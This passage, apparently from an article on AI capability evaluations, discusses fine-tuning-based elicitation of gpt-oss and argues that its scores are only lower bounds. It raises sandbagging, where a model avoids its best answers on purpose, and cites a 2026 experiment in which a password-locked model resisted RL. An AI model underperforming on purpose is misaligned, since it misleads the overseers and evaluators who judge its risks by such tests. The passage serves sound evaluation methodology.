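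The result is still a lower bound on the model's capability. A model that avoided its best answers could have passed the same test with a misleadingly low score. Jang and colleagues modelled their 2026 biology experiment on this setup, and their locked model resisted RL. Nothing in OpenAI's results suggests that gpt-oss was avoiding its best answers, but a rising score can't rule that out.

If a developer reports only that a model was fine-tuned, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model or of the training. For SFT, they need to know how good the demonstrations were and who wrote them, and for RL, how many of the training problems the model ever solved. A comparison run on another model would help in both cases.
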